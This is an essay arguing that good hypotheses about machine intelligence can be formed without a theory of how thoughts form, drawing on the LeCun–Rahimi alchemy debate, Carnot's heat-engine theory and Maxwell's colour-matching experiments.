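# Must we understand how thoughts are formed before forming good hypotheses about machine intelligence?

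## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Machine intelligence is the ability of a computer system to do things that take thought when people do them, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Most current debate about it concerns language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers often train them further to answer questions or carry out tasks. Psychologists know a good deal about how long people take to think, what they forget and which mistakes they make, and neuroscientists know something about the brain's cells and regions, but nobody has a complete account of how a person comes to have a thought. Some people conclude from this that nobody can yet say anything sound about machine intelligence.

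People who say we must first understand how thoughts are formed may mean any of three things. The first is that without this understanding, nobody can think of good hypotheses about machine intelligence. The second is that people can think of hypotheses but can't test them. The third is that nobody can say whether a machine thinks like a person. These claims need separate answers. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict how well next year's model will do at algebra and still have no idea whether it does algebra the way a pupil does.

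Davies (2026), in *We Can't Prove Humans Think, So Why Need Proof AI Thinks?*, writes that "no one has put forward a hypothesis" about machine intelligence, meaning that no one has reasoned step by step from the principles of a computer system to the conclusion that machines think. He does not ask for the same proof about people, because the operations behind human thought are unknown. He asks for it about machines because he believes that programs contain no unknowns, so anyone who thinks a machine thinks should be able to point to the lines of code responsible. That demand is fair for a payroll program but not for a language model, because its programmers wrote only the learning procedure, which then produced the model's billions of numbers. Miessler (2025), in *The Chinese Room Problem With the 'LLMs only predict the next token'*, starts from the opposite premise, that brains and language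 models are both opaque to us.

Part of Davies's case is that no description of light waves and nerve signals logically implies the experience of seeing red rather than blue. But this difficulty would remain even if we could fully explain how the brain produces its answers, so it gives no reason to wait for that explanation before forming hypotheses about machine intelligence.

James Fodor, then a doctoral candidate in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Melbourne, compared human and machine learning in *Neural networks don’t work like the human brain because they ‘learn’ differently* (The Next Web, 2022). Near the end, he concedes that "there's still much we don't know about how humans learn, understand and reason", but adds that "what we do know indicates humans perform these tasks very differently to AI systems". (Khomyakov reaches a similar conclusion from chatbots' errors in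 *Why don’t transformers think like humans?* (2025).) Anyone who thinks we need a theory of thought before we can compare humans with machines must also think that Fodor's admission of ignorance invalidates his conclusion.

### Deutsch's case for understanding first

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, made the strongest case for understanding thought first in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people. Deutsch is sure that such a program is possible because a brain is a physical object and, by the universality of computation, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do. Yet he wrote that nobody in 2012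 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in 1950. He blamed a wrong idea of what thinking is. He thinks people are distinctive because they create new explanations, which they do through conjecture and criticism.

Deutsch argues that the programmer must understand this ability beforehand, in passages of the full essay that readers quoted and disputed in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. For an ordinary program, such as one that converts temperatures, the programmer can specify the right outputs in advance. This does not work for a program meant to find a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the programmer lists the acceptable explanations, none of them will be new when the program prints it. Without a list, the program needs an algorithm for creating explanations, and nobody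 knows how to write one. Deutsch argues that breeding programs by artificial evolution does not avoid the problem, because somebody must judge which programs are thinking better, and an automatic judge would need the same ability.

Several participants objected. One wrote that a program could generate guesses about dark matter and check them against existing data without a human judge. Another replied that the number of possible guesses is hopelessly large unless the program can tell which ones are promising, and that nobody knew how to give it that ability. A more fundamental objection is that biological evolution produced human minds, although nothing in that process understood thinking or aimed at it. This seems to refute the claim that we must understand thinking first, but it leaves open how long a search without that understanding would take, and the dispute continues. *Why I no longer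 find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies Deutsch's reasoning to language models and concludes that nobody can program the creation of explanations until people understand how humans create them.

Deutsch gives people who want to wait for brain science less support than they might expect. He calls the problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". He demands that we understand what the ability consists in, and he thinks a single idea might supply that understanding. He is also writing about building a mind, not about forming hypotheses about a machine that already exists. His general view of science also counts against the claim about invention. According to the editorial introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that theories are "bold conjectures" which scientists test against evidence rather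 than derive from it. On that view, understanding starts with guesses, so it would be odd to forbid guessing until we understand.

### What makes a hypothesis good

Popper's view suggests that a good hypothesis lets us predict what we will observe, runs a real risk of being wrong, and gives better predictions than rival hypotheses. "Language models have no real understanding" fails this standard as it stands, because it rules out no observation. A hypothesis that meets it is "This model will add three-digit numbers correctly nine times in ten, and twelve-digit numbers less than half the time", which becomes interesting if a rival hypothesis implied that the length of the numbers would make no difference.

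Anyone can propose or check that second sentence without knowing how the model adds. It describes a regularity, which is a stable pattern in what a system does. A mechanism consists of the system's parts and the steps by which they produce what it does. Sailors had usable tide tables centuries before Newton explained tides by gravity.

We can also form hypotheses about thinking itself without a finished theory of thought. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they only associate, meaning that one thought calls up another without any inference. They distinguish association from inference by which interventions change the passage from one thought to the next, on the assumption that only certain non-rational interventions alter an association. One step of their argument needs the premise that an incorrect inference is still an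 inference. Philosophers disagree about what inference is, so the three argue that this premise, or one close enough to it, holds on each of three competing theories. Whether or not their conclusion is right, looking for a claim that holds on each competing theory is a useful way to work when we don't know which theory is correct.

### How a transformer works and learns

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the list at each position in the text with information from earlier positions. It compares the list with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and adds in a mixture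 according to the weights. In "Anna went to bed because she was tired", the list for "she" can draw heavily on the list for "Anna". Another small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final list into a probability for every token that might come next.

The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random, so its first predictions are useless. To train it, a program shows it real text and computes a penalty for each prediction. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. A procedure called backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, and the program moves all the weights a little in the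 better direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the result of training is an approximation of how likely each continuation is, given what came before, rather than a table of ready-made sentences. Before release, developers usually train the base model further on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's preferences between answers, which changes the same weights that hold its knowledge. They then freeze the weights, so the model learns nothing further while people use it. During use, a separate rule picks tokens from the probabilities, and a product may add search, other tools and stored notes.

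So a claim that "transformers" cannot do something might refer to the base model, the model after further training, or the whole product. Lin finds this kind of ambiguity in academic publishers' policies, two of which state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. He recommends asking which specific tasks are meant and how reliably a given system does them under documented conditions.

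Engineers know everything in this description but still don't know the mechanism behind most of what a model does. For example, knowing how the network got its weights isn't enough to know what procedure it uses to add 36 and 59.

### Three levels of description

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the standard way to separate such questions in his book *Vision* (1982). He asked what problem an information-processing system solves and why it solves that one, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. His example was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, and that paying for the goods in two batches comes to the same total. The register's procedure might be to add the rightmost digits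 first and carry, or it might work in binary. Its parts might be toothed wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil can solve the same problem by the same procedure as a register, using different physical parts.

"Thinking like a human" becomes testable once someone names a task and a level. Fodor's reasons show why the level matters. He notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 400 billion words. Reading that many at the speed he uses, 150 words a minute, would take about 5,000 years without a break (he gives nearly 4,000). He adds that brains cannot run backpropagation, and that people build structured concepts, such as that of a banana with its shape, colour and use, while AI systems "as far as we know" do not. The point about data is strong, because children learn to talk from far fewer words. But data and backpropagation both concern how a system learns, and two adults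 can learn long division in very different ways yet end up doing it identically. Only the point about concepts, which Fodor hedges, concerns what the trained network does with a sentence.

### From a match or a mismatch to a verdict

A typical argument that a machine thinks differently from us goes as follows. If the machine thinks like us on this task, it will show X. It does not show X, so it does not think like us on this task. The argument is logically valid. To use it, we need to know that people show X and have a reason to expect X from anything that works as they do, but we do not need a theory of how thoughts form.

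Testing a hypothesis about machine intelligence requires auxiliary assumptions, which are the things the test takes for granted besides the hypothesis itself. For example, most people who hear twenty random digits once cannot repeat them, while a language model with the same digits in its prompt might repeat them perfectly. The model's short-term memory may differ from ours, but inferring this from the comparison assumes that both had the same access to the list, which they did not. The person had to retain the digits, whereas attention lets the model draw on every earlier position, which is closer to reading them off a page. Strictly, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions is false. Another common assumption is that a system's performance (what it does in the test) reflects its competence (what it knows). A model may fail a reasoning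 test only because it misread the instructions.

People often argue that if a machine thinks like us, it will show X, and that since it does show X, it must think like us. This argument is invalid, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find it in research that compares neural networks with brains. Researchers report that a network's activity correlates with brain scans, then suggest that the network does what the brain does. Guest and Martin argue that the sound conditional is the reverse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. They picture two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the time, but studying the chip would teach us nothing about the cogs. Philosophers use the term underdetermination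 for cases like this, where different mechanisms fit the same observations.

Guest and Martin also notice that researchers apply the rule in only one direction. Engineers can make changes to a photograph of a panda that no person can see but that cause a network to label it a gibbon. If a match proved likeness, this failure should count heavily against likeness. Instead, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs different training or an extra component.

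Guest and Martin say in a footnote that they do not recommend deductive rules for problems of induction, and in practice evidence comes in degrees. Both arguments then become matters of probability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a match on some test has probability 0.9 if the machine and the person use the same process, and 0.6 if their processes differ. Before the test, the two possibilities are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a match makes the probability of "same" 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, and a mismatch makes it 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. A match is therefore weak evidence that the processes are the same, while a mismatch is much stronger evidence, though not proof, that they differ. With these numbers, it would take four independent matches to outweigh one mismatch.

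Other invented numbers give other verdicts, again from even odds:

| Test | Chance of a match if same | Chance of a match if different | "Same" after a match | "Same" after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A peculiarity that other processes rarely produce | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Doubtful instructions, so that even the same process often fails | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

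How much a match between machine and human behavior tells us depends almost entirely on how often a different process would produce the same match. A language model learned from text that people wrote, so it is likely to produce human-sounding sentences whatever goes on inside it, and those sentences are weak evidence. An odd pattern of errors or delays that the model could not have copied directly from its training text is stronger evidence. To estimate how rare such a pattern would be, a researcher needs some rival processes in mind and an idea of what each would produce. Not knowing how thoughts form makes this harder, because a researcher who can imagine only one process cannot judge how surprising a match is.

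## Steam engines before a correct theory of heat

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a major annual machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi, then at Google, said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well in practice but that nobody properly understands.

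Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and, more importantly, wrong. LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that blaming the field for its missing theory was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". Theorists like simple phenomena, he added, and study complicated ones only when they matter in practice. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could guarantee that training them would converge on a solution.

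In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that the alchemical approach speeds researchers up and fixes immediate problems. But he complained that experts talk about entire models working as a whole, which looks like magic to a newcomer, and he asked them for "simple experiments, simple theorems" about small building blocks. So neither he nor LeCun thought that engineers should stop work until they had a theory. Even the term "alchemy" is not purely derogatory, since Quanta Magazine (2021) describes alchemy as a useful and perhaps even necessary precursor of chemistry.

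If LeCun's history is right, we have less reason to wait for a theory of thought. But Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable technology in traditional sciences typically emerges from theoretical understanding, and treats AI as an exception. In VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, the researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert objects that the engineers of telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes built on natural science, while deep learning began from a metaphor about neurons rather than a clear understanding of intelligence.

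LeCun has the order of events right for the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt patented his most important improvement in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, but it relied on a false account of heat that physicists corrected only around 1850. Carnot complained that engineers were still improving their engines almost by chance.

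But Gilbert is partly right, because Newcomen and Watt knew a lot of physics. Newcomen filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Nobody could have designed this on purpose without knowing that the atmosphere presses on things, which physicists had established in the 1640s. Watt measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after each cooling. He improved the engine by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. But neither man knew what heat is, or how much work anyone could get from it.

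Steam engineers could also easily tell whether a change had helped, because they could measure how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. They did not face Deutsch's problem of judging which programs think better. The steam engine is therefore a good precedent for work on machines whose progress engineers can measure as easily. Language models partly qualify, since their prediction penalty falls in a regular way as they grow, but it isn't obvious that a lower penalty means better thinking.

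### Carnot's argument

Carnot, a French military engineer, wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. Like most physicists of his time, he took heat to be a fluid called caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones and which nothing can create or destroy. He thought that steam carries caloric from the furnace to the cold condenser, and that the engine gets its work from this fall in temperature, just as a water wheel gets work from falling water without using up any of it.

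Water that spills past the wheel does no work. Similarly, caloric that passes straight from a hot body to a cold one, without making anything expand, is a wasted fall. Carnot concluded that the best possible engine never brings two bodies of noticeably different temperature into contact. He described one that uses air in a cylinder with a piston. In the order that textbooks now follow, it works like this:

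1. The air touches a hot body and expands, pushing the piston out. It takes in heat from the hot body, so its temperature stays the same.
2. The operator removes the hot body. The air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives heat to the cold body, so again its temperature stays the same.
4. The operator removes the cold body. The piston compresses the air further, which warms it to its original temperature.

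The air is now back in its original state. At any given volume, it is hotter while expanding than while being compressed, so it pushes harder, and each cycle produces more work than it uses. The engine is also reversible, meaning that the operator can run every step backward, using the same amount of work to carry the same amount of heat from the cold body back to the hot one. This is possible because heat never crosses a large gap in temperature.

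Carnot's proof that no engine can outperform a reversible one is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that a reversible engine produces 200 units of work when 1,000 units of caloric fall from the hot body to the cold one, and that a better engine produces 250 units of work from the same fall. We could use 200 of those units to run the reversible engine backwards, which would lift all 1,000 units of caloric back to the hot body. Everything would be as it was at the start, except that we would have gained 50 units of work. By repeating the process, we could get as much work as we liked. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible, so the better engine cannot exist.

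The same argument applies to any pair of reversible engines, so they must all be equally efficient between the same two temperatures, whether they use steam, air or alcohol vapour. This is a good hypothesis in the sense defined earlier. It implies, before anyone does the experiment, that no change of working fluid will raise the limit on efficiency, and an engineer could refute it by building an engine that did better, as many inventors hoped to do.

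Carnot lacked a correct account of heat, but he had sound general principles from mechanics. Erlichson (1999) traces the ban on perpetual motion, and the rule that an engine should avoid irreversible changes, to the mechanics of Carnot's father, Lazare.

### The proof without caloric

In the 1840s James Joule, a brewer and physicist in Manchester, produced heat by friction and by turning an electrical generator. He found that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. In an 1843 experiment, he forced water through narrow tubes. Warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as lifting 770 pounds by one foot.

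In *On the Moving Force of Heat*, first published in German in 1850, Rudolf Clausius argued that friction disproves the caloric theory. If nothing can reduce the quantity of heat, then nothing can increase it either, yet friction does. Clausius concluded that an engine moves some heat from the hot body to the cold one, as Carnot thought, and at the same time converts some heat into work. The new theory therefore conflicted only with Carnot's additional claim that "no heat is lost".

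This correction removes Carnot's contradiction from the example above. With heat and work measured in the same units, the reversible engine takes 1,000 units of heat from the hot body, turns 200 into work and passes 800 to the cold body. The supposedly better engine also takes 1,000, but turns 250 into work and passes on 750. If we use 200 units of that work to run the reversible engine backwards, it takes 800 units of heat from the cold body and delivers 1,000 to the hot one. The hot body ends up with the heat it had before. We have gained 50 units of work, but the cold body has lost 50 units of heat, so the work did not come from nothing.

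William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, therefore wrote in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* in 1851 that Carnot's original demonstration "utterly fails", but added that this did not show that its conclusion was false. He repaired the proof with a new axiom that no machine can produce work by cooling matter below the temperature of the coldest thing around it. The combined engines in the example do this. Thomson pointed out that if such machines were possible, one could run on the heat of the sea until none was left.

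Clausius had published a repair the year before, using a different axiom. It states that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. Suppose the better engine needs only 900 units of heat to do 200 units of work, and passes on 700. If all of its work is used to run the reversible engine backwards, no work is left over, but the cold body has lost 100 units of heat and the hot body has gained 100, which the axiom rules out. A refrigerator also moves heat from cold to hot, but it uses work to do so. Thomson credited Clausius with the first sound proof, and noted that each of their axioms follows from the other.

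Thomson had been slower to give up caloric. Clausius recounts that Thomson saw Joule's results as an obstacle to Carnot's theory, but thought that abandoning Carnot's principle would lead to "innumerable other difficulties" that only new experiments and a rebuilt theory of heat could overcome. Without waiting for either, Clausius worked out what would follow from keeping most of Carnot's theory and dropping one assumption, then compared the results with measurements others had already made.

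One comparison concerned what happens when steam on the point of condensing expands in a cylinder that lets no heat through. The older theory, combined with the latest measurements, implied that the steam would end up too hot to condense at its lower pressure. Clausius deduced instead that part of it must turn to water. The engineer de Pambour had already found that the steam leaving a locomotive was always exactly at its condensing point. That counted against the older theory and fitted Clausius's deduction, but it would also have fitted a theory in which the steam neither condensed nor overheated.

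### The formula, and when atoms came in

Carnot's principle implied that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, but it did not supply the formula. Thomson noticed that the principle could provide a temperature scale that depends on no particular substance, such as the mercury in a thermometer. He eventually defined the scale by the heat that a reversible engine takes in and gives out. If it takes in heat Qh at the higher temperature Th, and gives out heat Qc at the lower temperature Tc, then

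Qc / Qh = Tc / Th.

By Joule's principle, the work is the difference between the heat taken in and the heat given out, W = Qh − Qc. The efficiency is the fraction of the heat taken in that becomes work:

efficiency = W / Qh = 1 − Qc / Qh = 1 − Tc / Th.

The temperatures must be in kelvins, which count from absolute zero, about −273 °C. Water boils at 373 K, and a mild room is at 293 K. Whatever its design, an engine working between these temperatures can turn at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent, of the heat that enters it into work. To raise this limit, an engineer must make the hot end hotter or the cold end colder.

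The formula can also be used to answer Carnot's question of whether heat does more work in falling from 100 °C to 50 °C or from 50 °C to 0 °C. At most 50/373, or 13.4 per cent, of the heat can become work in the upper fall, and 50/323, or 15.5 per cent, in the lower one. Believers in caloric could not have written down this formula, because they thought an engine gave out as much heat as it took in, which would make Qc equal to Qh and the work zero. Physicists kept Carnot's conclusion, but they had to replace his premise to get a usable number from it.

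None of this required atoms. In 1857 Clausius revealed, in *On the nature of the motion which we call heat*, that he had a definite picture of moving molecules before 1850 but had deliberately left it out of his earlier work. He wanted to separate what follows from general principles from what depends on a particular kind of motion. He now proposed that gas molecules fly in straight lines until they hit each other or the walls, that their impacts on the walls produce pressure, and that absolute temperature is proportional to the energy of their flight. James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1860 how the speeds of the molecules vary, and in the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann used the enormous number of ways molecules can share their energy to explain why heat flows from hot to cold. Some eminent scientists doubted that atoms existed until about 1908.

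Carnot, Clausius and Thomson established a regularity that holds for every heat engine, and physicists explained the mechanism later. That explanation let them calculate properties of particular gases and led them to see the flow of heat from hot to cold as overwhelmingly probable rather than strictly necessary, but it did not change the 21 per cent limit.

### The Wrights' wind tunnel

LeCun's aeroplane example needs more qualification. In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long and tested well over a hundred small model wings in it, varying the curve, the proportions and the angle to the wind. They also found that a standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had used since the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high. Their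 1902 glider had the lift they expected, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine.

Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed the mathematical theory of lift between 1902 and 1906, and the Wrights made no use of it. The aeroplane therefore came before a full theory, but the Wrights did know how lift changes with the shape and angle of a wing, because they had measured it. Their success supports LeCun against anyone who demands a complete theory first. It supports Rahimi at least as well, since testing a small model wing in a wind tunnel is the sort of simple experiment he was asking for.

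An aeroplane with fixed wings and a propeller doesn't fly the way a bird does, although both obey the same laws of aerodynamics. The Wrights could find out whether their machine would fly without determining how closely it resembled a bird. Similarly, engineers who build a capable machine without a theory of thought have not shown that it thinks as people do.

### False theories that worked

One objection is that we remember Watt, Carnot and the Wrights because they succeeded. LeCun's list leaves out the alchemists who spent centuries trying to make gold and the inventors who spent nearly as long on perpetual-motion machines. Picking examples after the event can make working without a theory look wiser than it was.

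In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan makes a similar complaint about theories. He attacks a form of scientific realism, the view that a theory's success gives us good reason to think it is at least roughly true. Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has explained a variety of things and led to confirmed predictions. He lists theories that he thinks met this standard but were false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (the substance that burning things supposedly release) and caloric. He also gives examples of the reverse, such as the theory of drifting continents, which did badly for some thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version. If Laudan is right, people in a scientific dispute can't tell from success alone which theory is true.

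A central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* is whether scientists abandon theories whole or whether some parts are more likely to survive. Stathis Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, defends realism by arguing that some parts are. He begins by shortening Laudan's list. Anyone can make a theory fit known facts, so he counts a theory as successful only if it predicts something that nobody used in constructing it. He also excludes theories from fields that did not yet have well-established background beliefs, which removes the humours. Psillos admits that caloric passes both tests. In such cases, he argues, we should divide the theory up and ask which parts produced the successes. If scientists kept those parts, the theory's success was a sign of the truth of those parts only.

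Some successes of the caloric theory did not depend on its claim that heat is a fluid. Newton's calculation of the speed of sound in air came out about 15 per cent too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, corrected it by noticing that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape. Physicists still accept that explanation. But Hasok Chang argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that the belief that caloric is a material substance, which scientists later rejected, was central to other successes of the theory. For instance, believers in caloric explained why things expand when heated by supposing that particles of caloric repel each other.

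Chang can point out that Carnot's proof depended on the conservation of caloric, so we can't dismiss the false premise as incidental. Psillos can reply that the conclusion was the part that mattered for predicting how engines behave, and that it survived. I think hindsight is the more serious difficulty for Psillos. We can divide Carnot's theory into sound and unsound parts because we know what replaced it. In 1824 even Carnot, who had doubts about the conservation of caloric, could not have done this with any confidence.

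By 1850 Carnot's conclusion had become easier to judge, because Thomson and Clausius could check it against measurements without first deciding what heat is. Thomson writes that he relied on it for about a year after he knew that the proof failed, because it seemed so probable. Clausius kept it partly because it agreed surprisingly well with experience. This kind of judgement is fallible, and Thomson also trusted a calculation of the Earth's age that turned out to be far too low.

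The objection from hindsight matters less for some claims than for others. A single counterexample, however we chose it, refutes the claim that nobody can form a good hypothesis about a system without correctly understanding how it works, and Carnot's is a clear one. LeCun's claim that devices "almost always" come before their theory is about frequency, so testing it would also require counting the failures. Laudan's list has the same weakness, since he chose theories that would make his point. We can't infer from either list how likely a successful but poorly understood method is to keep working.

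## Colour vision: three receptors inferred from behaviour

Nineteenth-century scientists worked out that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, mainly from what people said when asked whether two patches of light looked the same. Nobody measured the receptors one at a time until 1964. This history is relevant to someone who could accept the example of thermodynamics but still want to wait for a theory of thought, because heat engines don't think. Engineers can open a boiler and measure its temperature, whereas the scientists studying colour vision couldn't see the steps between what a person saw and what the person reported.

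### Young's guess and Maxwell's repair

Visible light spans a continuous range of wavelengths, from about 400 nanometres (violet) to about 700 (red). In *On the Theory of Light and Colours*, a lecture he gave in 1801 and published in 1802, the English physician and physicist Thomas Young asked how the eye could register so many. He thought it almost inconceivable that each point of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, held a separate particle for every wavelength. He concluded that the number of kinds of particle had to be limited, "for instance, to the three principal colours, red, yellow, and blue". By July 1802, in *An Account of Some Cases of the Production of Colours*, he had changed the three colours to red, green and violet, because the chemist William Wollaston had published a better description of the spectrum. Young was guessing about the details, and even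 the number three was only an example.

Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, rejected the theory in 1852. Heesen (2015) explains why in *The Young-(Helmholtz)-Maxwell Theory of Color Vision*, reading Young as assuming that light of a single wavelength never excites all three kinds of receptor. Spectral yellow would then look yellow because it excites the red and green receptors, and a mixture of red and green light should look the same. The mixture Helmholtz made was always duller than spectral yellow.

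Three years later the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell kept the three receptors and dropped the assumption. He proposed that light of any wavelength excites all three kinds to some degree. Green light then excites the violet receptors a little, which makes the mixture paler than pure yellow. Helmholtz's experiment had refuted Young's theory only when combined with the assumption that Maxwell dropped.

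Maxwell's change also led to a new prediction that others could test. If even the purest red light slightly excites the other receptors, people should see a redder red than any in the spectrum when those receptors are not responding. Maxwell suggested tiring them first, and Helmholtz had done the experiment by 1858. Helmholtz describes the method in *On the Recent Advances in the Theory of Vision*. The observer stares at blue-green light, which tires the receptors for green and violet, and then looks at the red of the spectrum. The observer sees an intense red with the tired part of the retina, while the ordinary red around it looks "covered with a whitish fog". By 1860 Helmholtz had accepted the theory in Maxwell's form. People usually call it the Young–Helmholtz theory, although Maxwell published the decisive change first.

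### Matching lights

In *On the Theory of Compound Colours* (1860), Maxwell describes a long wooden box with three adjustable slits at one end and two prisms inside. Each slit supplied light from one part of the spectrum, and its width set the amount. The observer looked through a hole at a field, half of which showed the mixture of the three lights and half a constant white. The observer asked for more red, say, or less blue, until the halves looked identical. The two observers were Maxwell and his wife, Katherine.

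One of his own matches, with the numbers giving the widths of the slits, was

18.5 scarlet + 27 green + 37 blue = white.

He then replaced the scarlet with orange and found

16 orange + 21 green + 37 blue = white.

Since both mixtures matched the same white, he subtracted one equation from the other:

16 orange = 18.5 scarlet + 6 green.

He had not compared these two lights directly. The subtraction relies on the rule that two matching lights still match after we add the same light to both or remove it from both. Because this rule holds well, we can use a few matches with white to predict a very large number of others, and any of these predictions could turn out false.

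Three adjustable lights, called primaries, were enough to match any colour, provided the experimenter could sometimes add one of them to the light being matched. A full physical description of a light takes far more than three numbers. For example, recording its strength every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780 takes 81.

An example with invented numbers shows how people's matches can depend on only three. Suppose that the eye has receptors called L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths, and that each kind gives a signal proportional to the light it absorbs. One beam of each colour produces these signals:

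| Beam | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Green | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Yellow | 65 | 50 | 0 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The red and green beams together give signals of 70 in L, 60 in M and 20 in S, and so do the yellow and blue beams together. A prism would separate one mixture into red and green and the other into yellow and blue, so the two are physically different. But they look identical because the receptors send the same signals in both cases, and nothing later in the brain can recover the difference. The numbers also reproduce Helmholtz's dull yellow, since yellow alone gives no S signal and matches the red and green mixture only if we add blue.

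To match any light, the experimenter adjusts three intensities to make three totals equal, which means solving three equations with three unknowns. A negative solution means that one of the primaries must be added to the light being matched. If the brain received four independent signals, three primaries would usually fail, and if it received only two, two primaries would be enough. Most people need three and never need a fourth, so exactly three independent signals must get through some stage between the light and the judgement. The experimenter can use almost any three primaries, as long as no mixture of two of them matches the third.

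The number three could have come from light itself. The physicist David Brewster believed that sunlight consists of only three kinds of light, so two lights that look the same must be physically identical. Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, recount how Maxwell tested this by placing a coloured filter between the eye and a pair of matching lights. The filter could break the match. For example, a glass that absorbs only yellow light would weaken a mixture of yellow and blue but not a matching mixture of red and green. If the two lights had been physically identical, any filter would have changed both in the same way.

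### What matching leaves open

We can learn from matching how many signals there are, but not how sensitive each receptor is to each wavelength. Suppose the eye's middle receptor responded to a wider range of wavelengths, so that its signal was always L + M instead of M. Both mixtures in the example would then give 70, 130 and 20, so they would still match. Any two lights agree in L and L + M exactly when they agree in L and M, because subtracting L from L + M gives M. A person with these receptors would therefore accept and reject the same matches as everyone else.

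Mathematicians call this kind of change an invertible linear transformation. Each new signal is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the old signals can be recovered from the new. There are nine weights, three for each new signal. Three of these numbers only set the units, so ordinary matches leave six undetermined. Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, complain that there is "an infinity of such transformations" to try, and that almost every serious supporter of the theory had proposed at least one new set of curves. For example, a camera whose sensors gave L, L + M and S would produce the same matches as human vision, even though its middle sensor was unlike any receptor in the human eye.

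Colour-blind people made it possible to narrow the choice. Many of them need only two primaries to match any light, and Arthur König, a student of Helmholtz, realised that their mistakes would be informative if they lacked one kind of receptor and the other two kinds were normal. In the example, a man without L receptors gets an M signal of 50 and no S signal from the five red beams, and the same from one yellow beam, so he can't tell them apart. If the middle receptor's signal were L + M instead, the red beams would give him 250 and the yellow beam 115, and he would easily see a difference. His confusions therefore favour one set of curves over another, which the matches of people with normal colour vision can't do.

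Wandell and colleagues show that we can calculate the curves from the matches of colour-blind people alone. Someone who lacks only L receptors and someone who lacks only S receptors both have M receptors. Each person's matches are compatible with a whole family of curves, but the two families share only one curve, apart from its scale, and that must be the curve for M. Using measurements from the 1930s and 1950s, they came within about 25 per cent of the modern standard curves over most of the spectrum, though they had to replace one old curve that they believe was drawn wrongly. The method also assumes that each subject simply lacked one receptor, which may not be true of all of them, because nobody had tested their genes.

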